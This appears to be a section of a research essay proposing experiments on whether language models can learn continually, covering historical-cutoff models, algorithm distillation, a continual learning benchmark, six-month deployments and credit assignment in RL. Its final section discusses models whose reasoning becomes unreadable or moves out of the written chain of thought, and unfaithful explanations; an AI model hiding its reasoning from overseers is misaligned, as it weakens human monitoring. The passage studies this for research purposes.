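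This is very weak evidence for either side. The models were given examples rather than a textbook, and had no RL on programming. They were also trained on scanned books, which are full of transcription errors. In a controlled comparison, models trained on raw machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, though simple cleaning raised this to 70%. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark about representing the past, the chat version of talkie scored 22.6 on knowledge questions, compared with 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. If talkie failed to learn programming from a textbook, we couldn't tell whether it lacked the concepts or was just a weak model. A fairer control would be a model trained on modern text with all programming removed and similar transcription errors added.

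Filtering training documents by date doesn't fully prevent contamination either. The 13-billion-parameter model talkie picked up information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, probably because some documents had the wrong date or a modern introduction. Its conversational training added more modern influence, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 took part in the practice chats. The TypewriterLM team avoided this by taking its instruction-training answers directly from historical documents.

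*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by measuring a model's surprise at events. Surprise is higher for events after a historical model's cutoff, but changes little over time for a modern Llama model. This average could miss a few leaked pages about the experiment's subject, so researchers should also test the model on that subject before giving it the books. Asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 is no substitute for using a historical model, because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes, this doesn't reliably remove later knowledge.

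The questions also have to test more than fluency. TimeCapsule, which was not trained on text about computers, described one as a "hypertrophied lung". The analogy is memorable, but it wouldn't help anyone write a program. Running the model's programs is a much better test, and it provides a reward for the RL copies without needing a modern judge.

Levine and colleagues mention a harder challenge from Demis Hassabis, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The model would have no textbook to learn the theory from, so a success would be extraordinary. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to discover it, so a failure would mean little.

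### Stopping the teacher early

Ending the teacher's recordings early in algorithm distillation, as Byrnes suggests, would be a less resource-intensive test of whether a frozen transformer can learn how to learn. Researchers would stop each recording when the teacher reached half of the best possible score, then let the frozen student practise new tasks. Meanwhile, the teachers would continue training to show what further learning could achieve, but the student would not be given recordings of this later training.

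Byrnes expects the student to stop improving at about the level where the recordings end. If it went well past that level and kept improving, it would have learned more than the teacher's strategies.

The original work on algorithm distillation, *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022), can't settle this question. Its teachers trained until they found the best policy, so the student never had to go beyond what it had seen. In one test, on a very small problem, the student did learn something more general than which options to pick. It learned to choose among ten options when the odd-numbered ones usually gave the highest reward, and then did well when the even-numbered ones usually did.

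*Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) came closer. In a maze with an invisible goal, performance in the training recordings never exceeded about 40% of the best possible, yet the frozen student scored 14.08, compared with 6.36 for the best policy in its data. The student also outperformed its data by 74% in a maze with a hidden key and door, and by 76% in a three-dimensional maze.

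These results look like what Byrnes said nobody had shown, but the recordings in the first two mazes came from a program that knew where the goal was and made fewer and fewer random moves, not from real learners. Suppose the program has five possible moves and still picks one at random half the time. It then makes its intended move 60% of the time and each of the others 10%, so a student that always copies the most common move will do better than its teacher just by leaving out the random moves. The student did have to find goals in places it hadn't trained on, which takes some exploration, but it didn't have to invent a better strategy.

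A decisive version would train a student on the histories of real learners, on tasks where the best strategy is different in kind from anything the learners do early on. In the Atari game Breakout, for example, good players tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces along the top. Researchers could end every recording before the first tunnel. They would also need a control student trained on the same episodes in random order. If it did as well as the main student, the main student would have learned nothing from the order in which the learners improved.

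A student that found the tunnel would refute the strong claim that imitation can't produce a learner, even if the method took too much compute to be practical. A sceptic could still object that an Atari game is far simpler than a new science.

The same idea works for RL without a teacher. Developers could reward a model for improving over sequences of 20 tasks, then freeze its weights and give it sequences of 500. If its scores levelled off at around the 20th task, it would have learned a routine for short sequences. The frozen-lake model's gains on sequences of eight tasks are a small step toward this test.

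### What the existing benchmarks measure

Most benchmarks for language models can't measure learning, even if a model attempts their problems one after another. Asawa (2026) explains in *Beyond Static Intelligence* that the problems are independent by design, so solving the first ten teaches a model nothing useful about the eleventh.

Some benchmarks do use sequences. LifelongAgentBench and SkillLearnBench test whether agents reuse skills from a predefined list, such as particular database commands. LoCoMo and MemoryBench test memory of long conversations. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) designed *Continual Learning Bench* to make agents discover something about their surroundings that they couldn't have learned in pretraining.

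In one of its six areas, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, with up to 15 exploratory queries for each question. The column names are cryptic, and electronics prices are in cents while other prices are in dollars. An agent that works this out early needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

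The researchers run each system twice, once with its memory and once with a fresh start on every problem. If $\bar r_{\text{mem}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{fresh}}$ are the average rewards and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible, the normalised gain is

$$\frac{\bar r_{\text{mem}} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}.$$

A system that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%. This separates learning from ability, because a strong model that learns nothing has a gain of zero. The reward column in the table below instead compares each system with GPT-5.4 starting fresh. These are the results published in June 2026, with the average cost of a run:

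| System | Model | Reward (%) | Gain (%) | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 | 30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 23.9 | 38.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2 | 31.5 |
| Everything in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 18.4 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 20.2 | 18.3 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 8.6 | 62.8 |
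| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 14.3 |

The best system achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement simply by keeping its whole history in context. Its lead over Claude Code is well within the margin of error. Most of the learning was in sales forecasting, radio monitoring and the database, while the gains in poker, epidemiology and an unfamiliar codebase were minimal.

The notepads did worse than the full history, which is evidence against the idea that notes can replace changes to the weights. Asawa gives an example in which an agent ignored notes that still applied because it decided they came from a different study. But nobody had trained these models specifically to write notes for this benchmark, and *Connect the Dots* suggests that such training helps.

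Asawa and colleagues point out that their sequences contain only tens of problems and that none of the systems changed its weights. The models are also older than GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark therefore measures how well some products learned from context in the first half of 2026, but provides little evidence about whether RL helped them do so. Developers could test this by measuring one model's gain before and after RL. The earlier version might be too weak to attempt the tasks, but comparing two checkpoints from the same RL run would still be informative.

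### Months in one job

Only a long deployment can show whether an agent keeps improving. Researchers would give copies of one model the same stream of work, such as maintaining a company's software for six months. One copy would stay frozen and start fresh on every task. Another would stay frozen but keep notes. A third would keep notes and also update its weights by RL from the results of its own work. A fourth would update its weights without rewards, by self-distillation from comments and corrections, to show whether any benefit of changing the weights depends on RL.

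Every month, each copy would also take a secret test on older tasks and unrelated skills. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that avoiding forgetting is only part of continual learning, because learning one thing should also make the next easier and sometimes improve the learner's grasp of earlier things. Researchers should therefore record how quickly each copy picks up a new tool in the first month and in the sixth. When a copy does badly on an old skill, they should briefly retrain it on that skill. If the skill returns much faster than it took to learn, the network had kept most of it.

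Six months of one agent's work provides little data. If copies of the agent succeed at about half of their tasks, distinguishing a five-percentage-point difference in success rate from chance takes roughly 800 tasks per copy, or 80 days at ten tasks a day. Fewer tasks are enough if every copy attempts the same ones, because some of the variation then cancels. Researchers would still need to repeat the experiment at many companies without letting the agents share what they learned.

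Sutton's view implies that both frozen copies will fall behind. People who think notes are enough expect the copy with notes to keep up on ordinary work, and Byrnes might agree if the job required no new concepts. Critics of sparse rewards would expect RL to add almost nothing in six months, because one company produces too few results to learn from. If the RL copy kept improving after the others levelled off and still passed its old tests, it would be a counterexample to the argument against token-level RL.

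Several things could produce a misleading curve:

- **Hidden resets.** Software around the agent may shorten its context or restart it without telling anyone, so a copy that should remember actually starts again. The opposite can also happen. A copy that supposedly starts fresh may find last week's solution in a shared folder.
- **New versions.** If the provider replaces the model in March, scores may jump because the company trained the new one on other people's data. Researchers need to fix the version and keep running the original on a sample of the tasks.
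- **Contamination.** A copy that updates its weights may train on the retention tests if they ever appear in its work, and will then seem to forget nothing.
- **Other learners.** Colleagues get better at giving instructions, which raises every copy's score. The copy that starts fresh shows how much of the improvement comes from them.

A sceptic could accept a good result but object that the task was easy to score. Researchers would then have to repeat the experiment on tasks whose results are slow or ambiguous, where the outcome may depend on how hard it is to get a trustworthy reward.

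### Tokens, turns and plans at equal cost

The evidence that larger units of credit help comes from comparisons, such as ArCHer's with PPO, that changed several things at once. A cleaner experiment would train the same model in three ways, with a critic that estimates the value of each token, each turn, or each plan covering several turns. All three versions would generate text one token at a time, learn from the same final reward, reuse data to the same extent, and use the same total compute, including the compute for the critic.

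The tasks would grow from 5 turns to 20 and then 80. Longer tasks are usually harder too, which would confound the comparison. If a model gets each turn right 90% of the time, it finishes 59% of 5-turn tasks, 12% of 20-turn tasks and 0.02% of 80-turn tasks. To keep the starting success rate at 25%, researchers would have to make each turn easier as tasks got longer, so that the model got 76% of turns right in the shortest tasks and 98.3% in the longest. Any difference would then come mainly from the difficulty of assigning credit.

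Experiments should compare how the computation needed to reach, say, 80% success grows with task length under turn-level and token-level training. Suppose turn-level training needs twice as much computation each time the task doubles in length, while token-level training needs four times as much. After six doublings, turn-level training would need 64 times its original amount and token-level training 4,096 times. A gap that keeps growing like this would support the critics of token-level credit. If token-level training instead needed three times as much computation as turn-level training at every length, developers could tolerate the difference.

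Defenders of token-level reinforcement learning could blame a bad result on a poor critic, so researchers would have to tune each method equally and check its value estimates against sampled continuations. Even if assigning credit to whole turns or plans worked far better, that would only show that assigning it to single tokens is inefficient.

### Varying how readable the reasoning is

To test whether unreadable reasoning helps a model learn, researchers could vary how readable the reasoning is during training. Rewarding clear writing would change what the model is learning to do, so they could instead have a second, frozen model rewrite some of the reasoning in plain English before the first model continues from it. In different runs, the second model would rewrite none, half or all of the passages. The reward would depend only on the final answer, and the training loss would include only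 the tokens that the first model wrote.

Rewriting the text could affect the results even if clarity makes no difference, and a capable rewriter might also correct mistakes. One control would therefore have the same rewriter change the wording just as much without making it clearer. Researchers would also limit every run to the same number of reasoning tokens and measure success on new problems every hundred updates.

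If unreadable text is an efficient private shorthand, learning should slow as the rewriter changes more of it, and the slowdown should persist after the model has had time to adapt. If the text is random drift, rewriting it should affect learning little more than the control does. If RL has been reinforcing noise that gets in the way, rewriting the text in plain English should make learning faster.

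A model might also show no difference because it can do most of the work without writing it down, as Astra increasingly can. Researchers would have to test it regularly without a chain of thought to see whether the reasoning had moved out of the text. They would also need to check faithfulness with planted hints, because a rewriter can make a false explanation clear. If plain English slowed learning by only a few per cent, developers of a continually learning model would have little excuse for giving it up.
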